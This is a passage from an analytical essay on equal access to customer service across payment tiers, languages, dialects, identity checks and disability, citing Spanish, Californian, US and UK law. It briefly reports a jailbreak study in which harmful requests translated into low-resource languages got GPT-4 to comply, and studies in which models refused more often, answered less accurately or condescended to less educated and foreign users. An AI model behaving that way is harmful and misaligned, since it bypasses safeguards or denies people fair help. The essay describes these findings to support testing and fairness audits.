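The most likely way to reconcile these provisions is to let Article 2(8) set the limits of the law and read "free" in Article 3(1) as referring to promotions. Someone in the free first month of a phone contract would then have the full right to reach a person, while someone on a permanently free plan would not. Users could argue that their personal data counts as payment. Article 2(8) refers to general consumer law, and EU rules on digital services already protect many consumers who provide data instead of money. But those rules do not treat data as an ordinary price, so the argument could fail.

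Spain's law is stricter than California's for the customers it covers. Customer service must be free and non-discriminatory, and Article 10(4) bars companies from using it to earn extra income from customers, whether direct or indirect ("ni directos ni indirectos"). This seems to rule out selling a faster support line, and perhaps also including one in a premium plan. The law does not require identical waits, however, since companies must give older and disabled callers priority on the phone.

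| Situation | California: AB 1609 | Spain: Law 10/2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Service that is always free | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Free trial | Unclear | Covered for basic services, unclear for others |
| Free plan alongside a paid one | Not covered | Probably not covered |
| Paying customer of a service with a free plan | Unclear, and literally not covered | Covered if the company is |
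| Selling faster support | Allowed | Apparently banned |

### AI assistants

Companies that sell AI assistants typically offer free, paid and business plans, and they often change their terms. In late 2025, OpenAI's and Anthropic's data terms differed mainly between consumers and businesses. OpenAI could train its models on the conversations of free and paying consumers unless they opted out. Anthropic also let consumers on free and paid plans choose whether it could train on their conversations. Neither company trained on business customers' conversations by default. A consumer who upgraded to a paid plan therefore got more use of the assistant but no stronger default protection.

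Support and compensation varied more. OpenAI advertised priority support and custom legal terms for its Enterprise plan. Under its consumer terms, both free and paying users could appeal a mistaken suspension by contacting support, but OpenAI did not promise a human reviewer or a deadline. The terms also capped OpenAI's liability, where the law allowed, at the greater of $100 or the amount the user had paid in the past year. A free user could therefore recover at most $100, and someone paying $20 a month at most $240, even if an error caused them equal losses.

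A business plan does not necessarily give the person using it more power. The employer usually controls the account, so an employee who loses access may have to persuade the employer before anyone contacts the AI company.

The laws above offer little help to a user whose assistant account has been closed. Article 20 covers platforms that spread users' content to the public, but conversations with an assistant are private. AB 1609 might exclude even paying subscribers, because the assistant has a free plan.

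### Whether free users have a claim

The argument against giving free users equal access is that human support costs money, paying customers fund it, and free users accepted a service that did not include it. If they dislike the terms, they can pay or leave. InternetWorks, the industry group that opposed AB 1609, warns in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026) that requiring equal support for everyone would lead to higher prices or fewer services.

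Having staff read free users' appeals could be expensive. Suppose a free service has a billion users and wrongly bans one in a thousand each year. If all of them appeal, along with 19 million spammers and others who were correctly banned, staff have 20 million appeals to read. At 15 minutes each and $30 an hour, that costs $150 million, though only 15 cents per user. Software could reduce the cost by first restoring accounts that were obviously banned by mistake.

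One objection is that users come to depend on a service after they join. Markus Giesler, a marketing professor quoted by Karadeglija, points out that social media have become very important to people's lives and careers, and that a suspension can have financial consequences. Someone who has spent 20 years building contacts and photographs cannot simply take them to a competitor. This dependence makes "pay or leave" a poor answer, especially when a banned user can do neither, though it does not by itself oblige a company to provide every kind of help.

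Another objection is that free users give the company valuable data. CHOICE, an Australian consumer group, argues that Meta should owe them a certain level of customer service because it extracts value from that data. This is a good reply to the claim that free users contribute nothing, but it would be a strange basis for equal access. If the right to support came from the value of the data, a user whom advertisers value highly would deserve better support than a poor user.

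The best objection is that a company should correct harm it causes, whatever the user paid. A driver who gives someone a free lift still has to drive carefully, and a company that falsely accuses a free user of a serious offence should likewise correct the accusation. CHOICE quotes Meta's admission in January 2025 that its systems were "making too many mistakes". The duty to correct such mistakes does not extend to problems the company did not cause, so it supports a common minimum for free and paying users rather than identical treatment.

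## Equal access across languages

The customer with the frozen account speaks little of the bank's main language, which can block access even if the bank applies the same rules to everyone. Paying for a premium plan helps little if the customer cannot explain the problem to the analyst.

### Where language blocks access

Language can stop the customer at four points:

1. The software misreads the request. The customer writes that a new employer has paid them for the first time. The assistant takes this for a question about when wages arrive, and answers it without mentioning the freeze.
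2. The option to reach a person is not translated. The chatbot responds to "agent" but not to the Polish or Arabic equivalent.
3. The queue for speakers of that language is longer, or nobody who answers it speaks the language.
4. The decision arrives in a language the customer cannot read. If it asks for a letter from the employer within five days, the customer may miss the deadline without knowing that there was one.

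A caller who reaches a person can still be cut off if that person doesn't speak their language. In March 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, Government Executive reported that the Trump administration had cancelled a contract for translating calls to the Department of Homeland Security. Forthcoming guidance would instruct staff at the US immigration agency to end a call if they were not fluent in the caller's language.

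Overall statistics can hide these failures. Edwards and Youdelman (2023), in *Medicaid Eligibility Call Centers*, list complaints about dropped calls, missing interpreters and wrong information about people's rights, and warn that the federal data on waits and abandoned calls may not reveal these problems. If a phone line cuts off 5% of its English-speaking callers and 45% of its Spanish-speaking ones, and a tenth of calls are in Spanish, the overall rate is 9%, which looks tolerable.

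### Test calls to Florida's Medicaid line

Those two rates come from test calls by UnidosUS, a Hispanic civil rights organisation, which has tested Florida's Medicaid phone line three times as the state rechecked who was still eligible after the pandemic. For the latest round, UnidosUS's *One Year Later* (2025), two staff members called at 9 a.m., 11 a.m., 1 p.m. and 3 p.m. on each weekday, one call in each language. They chose a language from the opening menu, then answered the same prompts in the same way, as someone renewing their coverage would. They hung up as soon as a person answered, to avoid taking time from real callers.

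| | July–August 2023 | January 2024 | Late 2024 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls | 40 in total | 49 English, 36 Spanish | 173 English, 175 Spanish |
| Average wait, English | 36 minutes | 66 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average wait, Spanish | Nearly 2.5 hours | 47 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Cut off, English | 10% | About 80% | 5% |
| Cut off, Spanish | 30% | About 82% | 45% |

The 2023 waits come from UnidosUS's *At Florida’s Medicaid call center, long and discriminatory delays prevent eligible families*. The 2025 report restates them as 34 minutes and two hours without explaining the change.

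In the second round, English speakers waited longer, which does not fit the pattern. But Florida Politics reported that the line cut off about four in five calls in each language, so the average waits are based on only about ten English calls and six or seven Spanish ones, too few for a useful comparison.

The latest round is much stronger evidence than the first. The gap in disconnection rates between languages is 40 percentage points, with a margin of error of about eight, and calling at the same hours rules out time of day as the cause. In the first round, if half the calls were in each language, the gap between 10% and 30% came from two dropped calls in one language and six in the other, a difference that could easily have been chance.

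The Spanish average of 54 minutes also leaves out the 45% of calls that never reached anyone. Most of the dropped calls ended quickly, after six minutes on average, although one lasted two hours and 14 minutes. Redialling would therefore add only a few minutes to a Spanish speaker's wait on average, but some callers would have to try several times. If disconnections are independent, about one Spanish speaker in 11 would be cut off three times in a row, compared with one English speaker in 8,000.

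Since the menus were equivalent and the callers navigated both successfully, the failure was in the queue. The calls do not show whether the person who answered spoke good Spanish or could fix a renewal. UnidosUS also did not test the menu's third language, Creole.

It is also unclear how many people lost coverage because of the phone line. Florida ended coverage for 1.3 million people between March 2023 and October 2024, 64% of them for procedural reasons. UnidosUS describes these 832,000 people as wrongly disenrolled, although some had probably stopped qualifying. Still, a bad Spanish line puts many people at risk, since UnidosUS estimates that 480,000 Latinos on Medicaid in Florida have limited English.

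### Why a fair share of staff is not enough

A phone line with few agents has longer waits than one with many, even when both are staffed in proportion to their calls. Suppose an English line has 100 agents and a Spanish line has ten, calls last six minutes on average, and every agent is busy 90% of the time. If calls arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about eight seconds in English and four minutes in Spanish. The English wait is shorter because, among 100 agents, someone is nearly always about to finish a call. With only ten agents, a few long calls can delay everyone in the queue.

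An agency that wants equal waits therefore has to give the smaller line more staff per caller or employ bilingual agents who take calls from either queue. The second option is usually cheaper because those agents can take other calls when the Spanish line is quiet.

### How AI models differ by language

If software answers before any person does, how well it works in each language also matters. *MMLU-ProX* (2025), a benchmark that tests 36 AI models on the same difficult exam questions in 29 languages, found gaps of up to 24.3% between widely used languages and those with little text online. The gap can be small for major languages. In Anthropic's published results, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, scored about 98% as high in Spanish as in English on a general knowledge test, but about 80% as high in Yoruba, a language with tens of millions of speakers in West Africa.

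Newer models make fewer mistakes, so these gaps may have narrowed. A Spanish speaker probably loses little by writing to a good current model in Spanish. Speakers of languages like Yoruba face a greater risk, and they are also less likely to find a human agent who speaks their language.

Safety training has varied by language too. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 complied with 79% of the requests in at least one of these languages, compared with less than 1% in English. That model is long out of date, but the result is a reason for a bank to test its assistant's safeguards in every language it accepts. Otherwise a thief could look for a language in which the assistant will skip an identity check.

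Handling a complaint takes several steps, and small differences in accuracy at each step add up, so exam scores do not show how well an assistant does it. Suppose getting a complaint about a freeze to the right analyst takes six steps, and the assistant gets each one right 98% of the time in the bank's main language and 93% in another. If the mistakes are independent, 89% of customers reach the right analyst in the main language and 65% in the other. The bank could measure its own rates by having native speakers write the same few hundred problems in each language and counting how many reach the right person. Machine-translated test messages would be cheaper but less realistic, since real customers misspell words and mix languages.

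### Spain's official languages

Spain's Law 10/2025 protects only speakers of the country's official languages. In a region with an official language besides Spanish, such as Catalan or Basque, a customer can complain in that language or in Spanish. Under Article 8, the customer can also ask for personal service in the regional language if the company operates in the region. Article 13 requires the company to answer a complaint in the language the customer used.

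Article 9 also requires companies to train their customer service staff in the regional languages, and this training duty extends to the people who design and manage automated tools. A chatbot that cannot understand a request in Basque to speak to a person would be hard to reconcile with this duty.

These rights depend on the customer's region, so a Catalan speaker in Madrid cannot use them. Romanian and Arabic speakers cannot use them anywhere in Spain, no matter how many of a company's customers speak their language.

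The three-minute rule for 95% of requests has a gap even for official languages. The law, as published in the BOE, requires companies to measure waits across all the territory where they operate. If 4% of a company's requests are in Basque, all of those customers could wait an hour without the company missing its 95% target. Separate figures for each language would close the gap, and the company needs them anyway to plan its staffing.

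The separate statute for banks now includes similar rights. Customers can complain in the region's official languages and must receive the decision in the language they used. Banks must also consider a customer's circumstances, including being a foreigner, when providing personal service. The statute does not mention foreign languages, but a customer could argue that a bank fails to consider their circumstances if it serves them in a language they do not understand.

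### US duties after Executive Order 13166

In the United States, language duties have depended mainly on Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which prohibits discrimination by race or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* (2025) explains how this came to cover language. In 1974 the Supreme Court ruled against a school district that taught Chinese-speaking children only in English, because the policy in effect excluded them. This is disparate impact, meaning discrimination judged by results rather than motive. In 2001 the Court held that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI, which left enforcement to federal agencies.

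Executive Order 13166, issued in 2000, required agencies to make their own services accessible to people with limited English and to see that the bodies they funded did the same. How much a funded body had to do depended on how many people spoke a language, how often it dealt with them, the cost, and how important the service was, so an ambulance service would have to do more than a golf course.

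Most of this has gone since March 2025:

- President Trump's Executive Order 14224 made English the official language and revoked the 2000 order. It does not require agencies to stop offering services in other languages.
- The Department of Justice then withdrew its language guidance for bodies that receive federal money.
- In July 2025 it suspended its website on the subject, according to its notice *Limited English Proficiency* (2025), and issued new guidance that, in the department's own description, puts English proficiency ahead of multilingual services.
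- A rule from the Department of Justice (2025), in force since 10 December, removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The Department of Transportation has made the same change.
- The health department, HHS (2026), followed on 23 July. According to LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, it did so without public consultation and with immediate effect.

The last of these matters most for a Medicaid phone line. Someone complaining to HHS under the old regulations could point to Spanish speakers waiting four times as long. Under Title VI, they would now have to show that the state intended to treat Spanish speakers worse, and waiting times rarely prove intent.

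Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act provides a second protection in health care. The National Health Law Program (2024), which advocates for people with low incomes, explained that HHS's rules under Section 1557 also covered unintentional discrimination. HHS stated in a December 2024 letter that language help must be free, accurate and timely. A 54-minute queue that drops nearly half its callers does not seem timely. UnidosUS announced that it would file a civil rights complaint, and Section 1557 now gives such a complaint its best chance of succeeding.

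None of these rules would help the customer of an ordinary private bank, unless the bank received federal money for the programme concerned.

### California's contract translations

California does regulate private businesses, but mostly at the moment of sale. Section 1632 of its Civil Code applies when a business negotiates certain contracts mainly in Spanish, Chinese, Tagalog, Vietnamese or Korean. The business must give the customer a translation of the contract before they sign. If it doesn't, the customer can cancel. The rule covers most consumer credit, car leases and home rentals of more than a month. It does not apply if the customer negotiates through their own adult interpreter who is fluent in both languages.

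The duty to translate depends on the language of the negotiation, so a lender that sells only in English does not have to provide a translation. A lender whose chatbot explains a loan in Vietnamese may well have to provide one, even if none of its staff speak the language.

The section gives customers little protection after the sale. It covers later documents that substantially change the customer's rights, but not routine ones such as statements. Its list of contracts does not include ordinary bank accounts, so a bank could probably sell an account in Spanish and send notice of a freeze in English.

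### Whether machine translation solves the problem

The Justice Department's July 2025 guidance directs agencies to use AI and machine translation to reduce the cost of manual translation, and to consider offering services only in English where the law allows, according to Family Voices' *DOJ Language Access Guidance* (2025). Slator's *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’* reports that the guidance backs AI translation alongside the cuts in its title.

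There is a good case for the software. It is available at any hour and in languages for which a small agency could never hire staff. It could also shorten queues by letting English-speaking agents talk to Spanish speakers through live translation. Both groups could then share one queue, and Florida's Spanish speakers would no longer depend on a small separate team. English speakers would wait slightly longer, which seems fair. An imperfect translation is usually a clear improvement for someone who would otherwise understand nothing they are told.

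Translation does not give the person who answers any power over the case. A clerk who can only read out the notice can now read it out in Arabic, but still cannot change the decision. If bilingual caseworkers used to decide cases as well as interpret, an agency that cuts interpreting to save money may also lose people with the authority to decide.

Mistakes also matter more in some places than others. In a live conversation the agent can notice a puzzled answer and ask again. The reader of a letter cannot, and a fluent mistranslation gives no sign that anything is wrong. The worst errors in a decision letter are those that lead someone to lose money or a right:

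| Part of the letter | Possible error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "Not lifted until" becomes "lifted until" | Customer sends nothing and waits |
| Deadline | 5 June becomes 6 May | Customer believes it is too late to appeal |
| Condition | "Payslip or contract" becomes "payslip and contract" | Customer gives up for lack of a document |
| Who must act | "You must ask your employer" becomes "we will ask" | Nobody contacts the employer |
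| Right to appeal | "You may appeal" becomes "you may call" | Customer phones and misses the deadline |

An overall accuracy score is a poor guide to whether a translated letter is safe to send, because a single wrong date can do more harm than ten awkward phrases or wrong verb endings.

US health-care rules make a similar distinction. Under Section 1557, providers and insurers that receive federal money may use machine translation, but a qualified human translator must review it when the text is critical to a person's rights or benefits, when accuracy is essential, or when the source is complex or technical. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, still contained this requirement on 26 July 2026, three days after HHS announced its change to the Title VI rules.

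The rule works better for letters than for conversations, because a human can check a letter before it goes out, but nobody can review live speech before the patient hears it. Mondaq, a legal news service, notes that the framework neither clearly includes nor excludes AI, and that a qualified interpreter must follow professional ethics, including confidentiality. The safer reading of the rule is therefore that a call that could end someone's coverage requires a human interpreter.

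Checking translations need not cost much. Suppose a bank has 40 standard reasons for its decisions and serves customers in ten languages. If a translator takes 20 minutes to check each of the 400 texts, at €40 an hour, the whole set costs about €5,300. Software can then insert the customer's name, the date and the sum. Only letters with unusual reasons would need a fresh check, and the bank has reason to pay for it because these letters would include some of the most important cases.

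### The frozen account in a second language

Suppose the bank adds good machine translation and changes nothing else. The customer can now explain that the payment is their wages and ask for a person. But the call-centre worker who replies cannot lift the freeze, so the bank still fails the escalation test.

Now suppose the call-centre worker can pass the case to a fraud analyst, who talks to the customer through the same software. The employer is local, so the payslip, which is the most important evidence, is in the bank's own language and needs no translation. The analyst lifts the freeze that afternoon. Any small mistakes in the conversation do no harm, because the analyst can ask about anything unclear.

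If the analyst refuses instead, the customer depends on the letter. The bank should send it in the customer's language, using checked text for the reason, the deadline and the right to complain, and attach the original so that an ombudsman or a bilingual friend can find a mistake later. If the two versions give different deadlines, the bank should honour the translated one, because the bank chose the software and the customer had no way of knowing that the date was wrong.

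## Equal access across social groups and proof of identity

A customer who writes in the bank's main language can still get worse service because of how they write it. Dialect, schooling, disability and age can all affect whether someone gets past an automated system, and identity checks can too.

### Dialect and customer service chatbots

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested Amazon's shopping assistant, Rufus, with 720 prompts. They took questions that Amazon had suggested or shoppers had asked, and used software to rewrite them in five dialects besides standard American English. They also made versions without punctuation and with typos. One missing verb was enough to make Rufus misinterpret a question, and it gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean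 English.

Rufus gave a wrong answer in 6 of 108 cases when a product question included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?" It failed in 25 of 36 cases when the question left the verb out ("This jacket machine washable?"), because it searched for other products instead of answering. Leaving out "is" is a regular feature of African American and Singaporean English. A bank's assistant with the same fault might respond to "my account frozen" with instructions for freezing a card.

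Software wrote the dialect messages, so real speakers might get different results, and Amazon may have improved Rufus since the test. But a few dozen messages revealed the fault, so a company has little excuse for not running a similar test.

### How models judge the writer

A model can also interpret a message correctly but rate its writer lower because of dialect. The best-known evidence is *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), the preprint of a study by Hofmann and colleagues published in *Nature* the same year. The researchers gave tweets in African American English, and standard English versions of them, to models up to GPT-4 and asked about the people who wrote them. Without any mention of race, the models assigned speakers of African American English less prestigious jobs and, in hypothetical trials, were more likely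 to convict them and sentence them to death. When race was explicit, the same models described African Americans much more positively.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Harvey and colleagues point out that the crowdworkers who wrote the standard versions often made them more formal and removed swear words, so the models may have been reacting partly to swearing.

Later studies of open models give a mixed picture:

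- *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six models on more than 17,000 tweets and their translations into standard English. All six preferred to continue a text in standard English even when it began in African American English. Depending on the model, the two versions of a tweet got different sentiment labels (positive, negative or neutral) in 15% to 53% of pairs.
- Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected more than 24,000 responses from two smaller models on sensitive topics such as race and religion. The models refused more often when the user stated that he was Black. When the instruction was in African American or Singaporean English, they almost never refused, but their answers were less sanitised and more negative.

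The second result does not refute Hofmann and colleagues, because a model can answer someone's question and still produce negative judgments about them. The sentiment labels matter more for escalation, because if a company uses them to decide which complaints staff read first, two customers with the same problem could be placed differently in the queue. Mistranslation probably explains little of the difference in labels. For one model, Gemma 3, the labels agreed in 85% of all pairs and in 87% of the pairs where the translation seemed reliable.

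Models have also given poorer answers to people who seem less educated or less fluent in English. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, put short user biographies in front of 1,817 multiple-choice questions. On the 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 were all less accurate for users with little education or limited English. Claude refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the user was a foreigner with little education, compared with 3.61% without a biography. The other two models showed no such rise. The researchers found condescending or mocking language in about 44% of Claude's refusals to less educated users.

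The researchers acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves to a chatbot that way. But a bank's assistant may get similar information from the customer's file. These models are now old, and the open models in the newer studies are much weaker than the best of late 2026, so a bank cannot tell from these results whether its own assistant has the same faults. It can find out by sending the assistant matched complaints that differ only in dialect or customer profile, using the usual sample-size formula to decide how many to send.

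### When only uncertain cases reach a human

Some organisations send a case to a human only if the model is unsure about it, which tends to happen more often for groups with little data behind them. Sargeant and colleagues analyse whether this is lawful in the UK. They measure uncertainty as entropy:

$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Suppose *p* is the predicted chance that an applicant will repay a loan. *H* is 0 when *p* is 0% or 100%, and 1 when *p* is 50%. If a lender treats any prediction with *H* above 0.8 as uncertain, that covers values of *p* between about 24% and 76%. An applicant with a long credit history and a 90% chance of repaying has an *H* of 0.47. Another applicant with the same income, who arrived in the country two years ago, has a predicted chance of 70% and an *H* of 0.88.

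The lender can withhold the prediction in the newcomer's case and have a loan officer decide alone, or it can show the officer the prediction with a yellow flag. Withholding puts more people from under-represented groups through slower manual review. Flagging keeps everyone in the same process, but an officer who sees the flag might refuse someone the model would have approved. Sargeant and colleagues find such a refusal the most troubling outcome. They cite research on bail judges, rather than lenders, in which most human overrides were no better than random or favoured people who were already advantaged.

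An uncertainty threshold is formally neutral, so it probably isn't direct discrimination under the UK's Equality Act 2010. It can be indirect discrimination if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the lender cannot show that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Withholding is harder to justify as proportionate, because the lender could have recalibrated the model or used flags instead. The analysis relies on hypothetical cases, so it does not show how many people either design would harm.

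Equality law is also in tension with data protection law. A firm can avoid the UK's safeguards for solely automated decisions by meaningfully involving a human, but that human may introduce bias that the Equality Act prohibits.

The reverse problem is at least as serious for the customer with the frozen account. If the fraud filter gave a 99% probability that a thief had taken over the account, its uncertainty score would be only 0.08, and a bank that refers only uncertain cases would never show this one to an analyst. Uncertainty can be a good reason for a bank to start a review unprompted, but when a customer asks for one, the bank should provide it whatever the uncertainty score.

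### The GSA study of remote identity checks

To prove their identity remotely, people typically photograph an identity card and take a selfie. Software then checks that the card is genuine, that the faces match, and that the selfie shows a live person. The US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for federal agencies, tested five commercial products with 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports how often each product rejected a genuine person. The paper gives the products animal names to keep the vendors anonymous.

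| Product | Genuine people rejected | Range treated as equal | Groups outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | 6.0–15.0% | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | 6.4–22.2% | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | 9.7–19.5% | Asian American and Pacific Islander people, rejected less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | 10.3–21.3% | Black people and people with the darkest skin tones, rejected more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | 44.9–61.3% | None |

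The researchers calculated each range by resampling the participants 1,000 times, to allow for chance and for the number of groups they compared. A product that stays within its range may still treat groups differently. Only 576 participants had the darkest skin tones, and Badger, Wombat and Hedgehog all had rejection rates close to the upper limit for them.

The ranges are also wider than a federal standard would allow. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation, the digital identity guidelines from the standards agency NIST limit each group's error rate to 25% above the overall rate. For Marmot, that limit would be about 13%, so a group with a 14% rejection rate would pass the study's test but fail the standard. The comparison is rough because the study counted every kind of failure, including bad photographs.

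Hedgehog treated all groups about equally, but only by rejecting more than half of everyone.

The true failure rates could be higher or lower than these. The study left out people who gave up partway, who may have had the most trouble. But it did not tell participants whether they had passed, so those who failed could not try again, as real applicants often can.

GSA had held off adding facial recognition to Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service, because of concerns about equity. By 2024 it was adding face matching to meet the NIST standards. It defended its choice of vendor by citing strong results in NIST's tests, according to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024). Those tests cover only the matching algorithm, as Fatima and colleagues note, so they would not detect a product that fails because people cannot photograph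 their card properly. GSA planned to release full peer-reviewed results of its study in 2025.

### After a failed check

Trying again solves the problem only if the failure was due to chance. If a product rejects 10.5% of genuine people and attempts are independent, only about one person in 860 fails three times in a row. But someone with a scratched card or a poor camera will probably fail every time, and needs a different kind of check.

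A video call lets an employee compare a person's face with their ID card, which helps if the software has trouble with the person's skin tone, but not if they lack a suitable phone or a good connection. *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026) identifies a continued need for in-person checks, or for methods that do not require identity documents, to avoid excluding such people. An official told GovExec (2024) that Login.gov users would keep both in-person and remote options. GSA had completed a pilot of in-person checks that March, according to Biometric Update's *US congressional investigator specifies Login.gov's persistent technical issues*. Office visits can also be impractical, as for the Social Security recipient in Alaska whose nearest suitable office was a flight away.

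If an agency offers no other way to prove identity, a person who fails the selfie check is effectively refused the benefit without anyone considering whether they are entitled to it.

Blind people can fail selfie checks because the instructions are visual. For example, an app may ask them to centre their face in an oval they cannot see. *Essential, Yet Overlooked* (2026), which draws on Reddit posts and 16 interviews with blind and low-vision people in the US, finds that inaccessible checks push them into less secure channels. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but the finding undermines the idea that a stricter check always makes a service safer, because the people it locks out may end up proving who they are with a birth date and a social security number, which thieves can buy. The study recommends that governments introduce selfie checks only alongside an equivalent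 that works without sight.

A failed check can do extra damage when an organisation already suspects fraud. Suppose the bank asks 600 innocent customers with frozen accounts for a selfie, using a product as good as Marmot. The product would wrongly reject 63 of them, and an analyst might take each rejection as further evidence of theft. A product like Dingo would wrongly reject Black customers more often than others. The bank should therefore record a failed selfie as an unfinished check, and offer customers another way to complete it without having to requalify.

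### Adjustments for disabled people

Disability law often requires an organisation to change its usual procedure for an individual. In the UK, the Equality Act requires service providers to make reasonable adjustments when their way of working puts disabled people at a substantial disadvantage. Providers must plan for these adjustments in advance and cannot charge disabled people for them. For example, a bank whose selfie check does not work for blind customers should have another identity check ready before anyone complains.

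UK public bodies must also check for discrimination before anyone has shown that it exists. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by not taking reasonable steps to find out whether its facial recognition software was biased. The claimant did not have to prove that it was. Sargeant and colleagues point out that private lenders have no equivalent duty.

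The Americans with Disabilities Act similarly requires businesses open to the public to make reasonable modifications, unless these would fundamentally alter the service. Its regulations also require automated phone menus to work in real time for callers who use a relay service, which converts between speech and text.

That helps deaf callers more than people whose speech the software misunderstands. Someone with dysarthria, a condition that slurs or slows speech, may repeat "agent" ten times without the system recognising the word. A simple safeguard is to connect any caller to a person after two failed attempts, without asking why they failed. Spain's Law 10/2025, as published in the BOE, requires companies that provide customer service by phone to offer messaging and video calls suitable for people who have difficulty speaking or hearing, explicitly including those with dysarthria.

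The Spanish law is less clear about whether people have to prove a disability. Article 4 ties the choice of how to communicate to the person's certified disability ("discapacidad acreditada"), but Article 15 presumes that customers are vulnerable if they say they are. The presumption is the better rule for a phone line, because a caller who cannot get through has no way to submit a certificate.

Organisations can also build adjustments into their software. Jerry, Moreno and Martínez (2026), in *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs*, propose a system that scores AI-written text for readability and accessibility, and sends it to a human reviewer if the score is below the threshold for the intended reader. They built it for medication instructions, but it could also stop an unreadable refusal letter from being sent. They have not yet tested it with users.

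### Disparate impact in US law

Disability law can require different treatment, whereas US disparate impact law concerns identical treatment that has unequal results. A claimant first shows that a neutral practice harms one group more than others. The organisation can answer that the practice meets a real need, but the claimant can still win by identifying an alternative that meets the need with less harm.

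Suppose a state agency used Dingo. Black applicants could point to their higher rejection rate, and the agency would reply that it has to prevent fraud. The applicants could then suggest Marmot, which rejected fewer people and showed no detectable gap. The agency might still win, because GSA's published results do not show how well either product stops fraud.

This kind of claim has become much harder to bring. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, making it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and telling agencies to give its enforcement low priority. The Department of Justice and the health department have since removed disparate-impact liability from their rules for bodies they fund. In lending, the CFPB moved in November 2025 to remove it from Regulation B. Under that change, a lender whose neutral rule shuts out one group would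 violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act only if it intended to discriminate, for instance by using postcodes as a stand-in for race. The lender's duty to send adverse action notices is separate.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, and the Supreme Court recognised it in housing law in 2015. Workers and tenants can therefore still sue, though with less help from federal agencies.

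Opponents argue that judging organisations by their results pushes them to balance those results by race to avoid lawsuits, which means treating individuals differently because of their race. They add that a gap can have causes outside the organisation's control. If one group has lower incomes on average, a lender that assesses everyone's income correctly will still refuse a larger share of that group's applicants.

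Supporters reply that intent is a poor test for software, which has no motives. The people who bought Dingo may never have thought about skin tone, and a law against only intentional discrimination gives them no reason to consider it. Supporters also point out that the law does not ban every gap, since an organisation can justify a practice it needs.

The opponents' argument is stronger for loan approvals than for access. Borrowers differ in their ability to repay, so equal approval rates are not obviously right. But everyone in the GSA figures was genuine, so the correct rejection rate was zero for every group. An agency can reduce a gap in rejection rates by buying a better product or giving clearer instructions for taking the photograph, neither of which treats anyone differently because of race. The same applies to a chatbot that misunderstands sentences with a missing verb.

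### Priority for older and disabled customers

Spain's Law 10/2025 goes beyond removing barriers by requiring companies to guarantee priority on the phone to disabled customers and anyone aged 65 or over. The separate statute for banks requires phone staff who can help vulnerable customers, but its customer service section does not mention priority. An older bank customer could still argue that the right to priority applies, because Law 10/2025 fills gaps in the banking rules.

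Giving some callers priority makes the others wait longer. Suppose 20 callers are waiting for one agent, who takes six minutes per call. If the agent answers them in random order, they wait 57 minutes on average. If four of them have priority, those four wait nine minutes on average and the other 16 wait 69. If 12 have priority, as might happen at a company with mostly older customers, those 12 wait 33 minutes on average and the other eight wait 93. As more people get priority, each of them gains less and everyone else waits longer. At a company that answers nearly everyone within three minutes, as the law intends, priority makes little difference to anyone's wait.

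Letting some callers go first can make access more equal, although it conflicts with a literal reading of equal access. The test also counts effort and outcome, and waiting on the phone is only part of what it takes to solve a problem. A customer who uses the app easily might lift a freeze in ten minutes by uploading a payslip. Someone who cannot read the screen has to call, and may need a longer conversation. Priority on the phone can bring the second customer's total effort closer to the first's. Premium plans also offer priority, but to people who can pay, whether or not they have more trouble than others.

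Age is a crude measure of who needs this help. A 66-year-old software engineer with a question about a statement would go ahead of a 30-year-old whose wages are frozen and whose rent is due in four days. A company could reduce this unfairness by also giving priority to urgent cases, which the law does not appear to forbid. It could then compare how long each group takes to get a decision after the first attempt, on any channel. If older customers still take longer than others, the priority is compensating for a real disadvantage. If they get decisions much sooner, the company has given them more priority than equal access requires.
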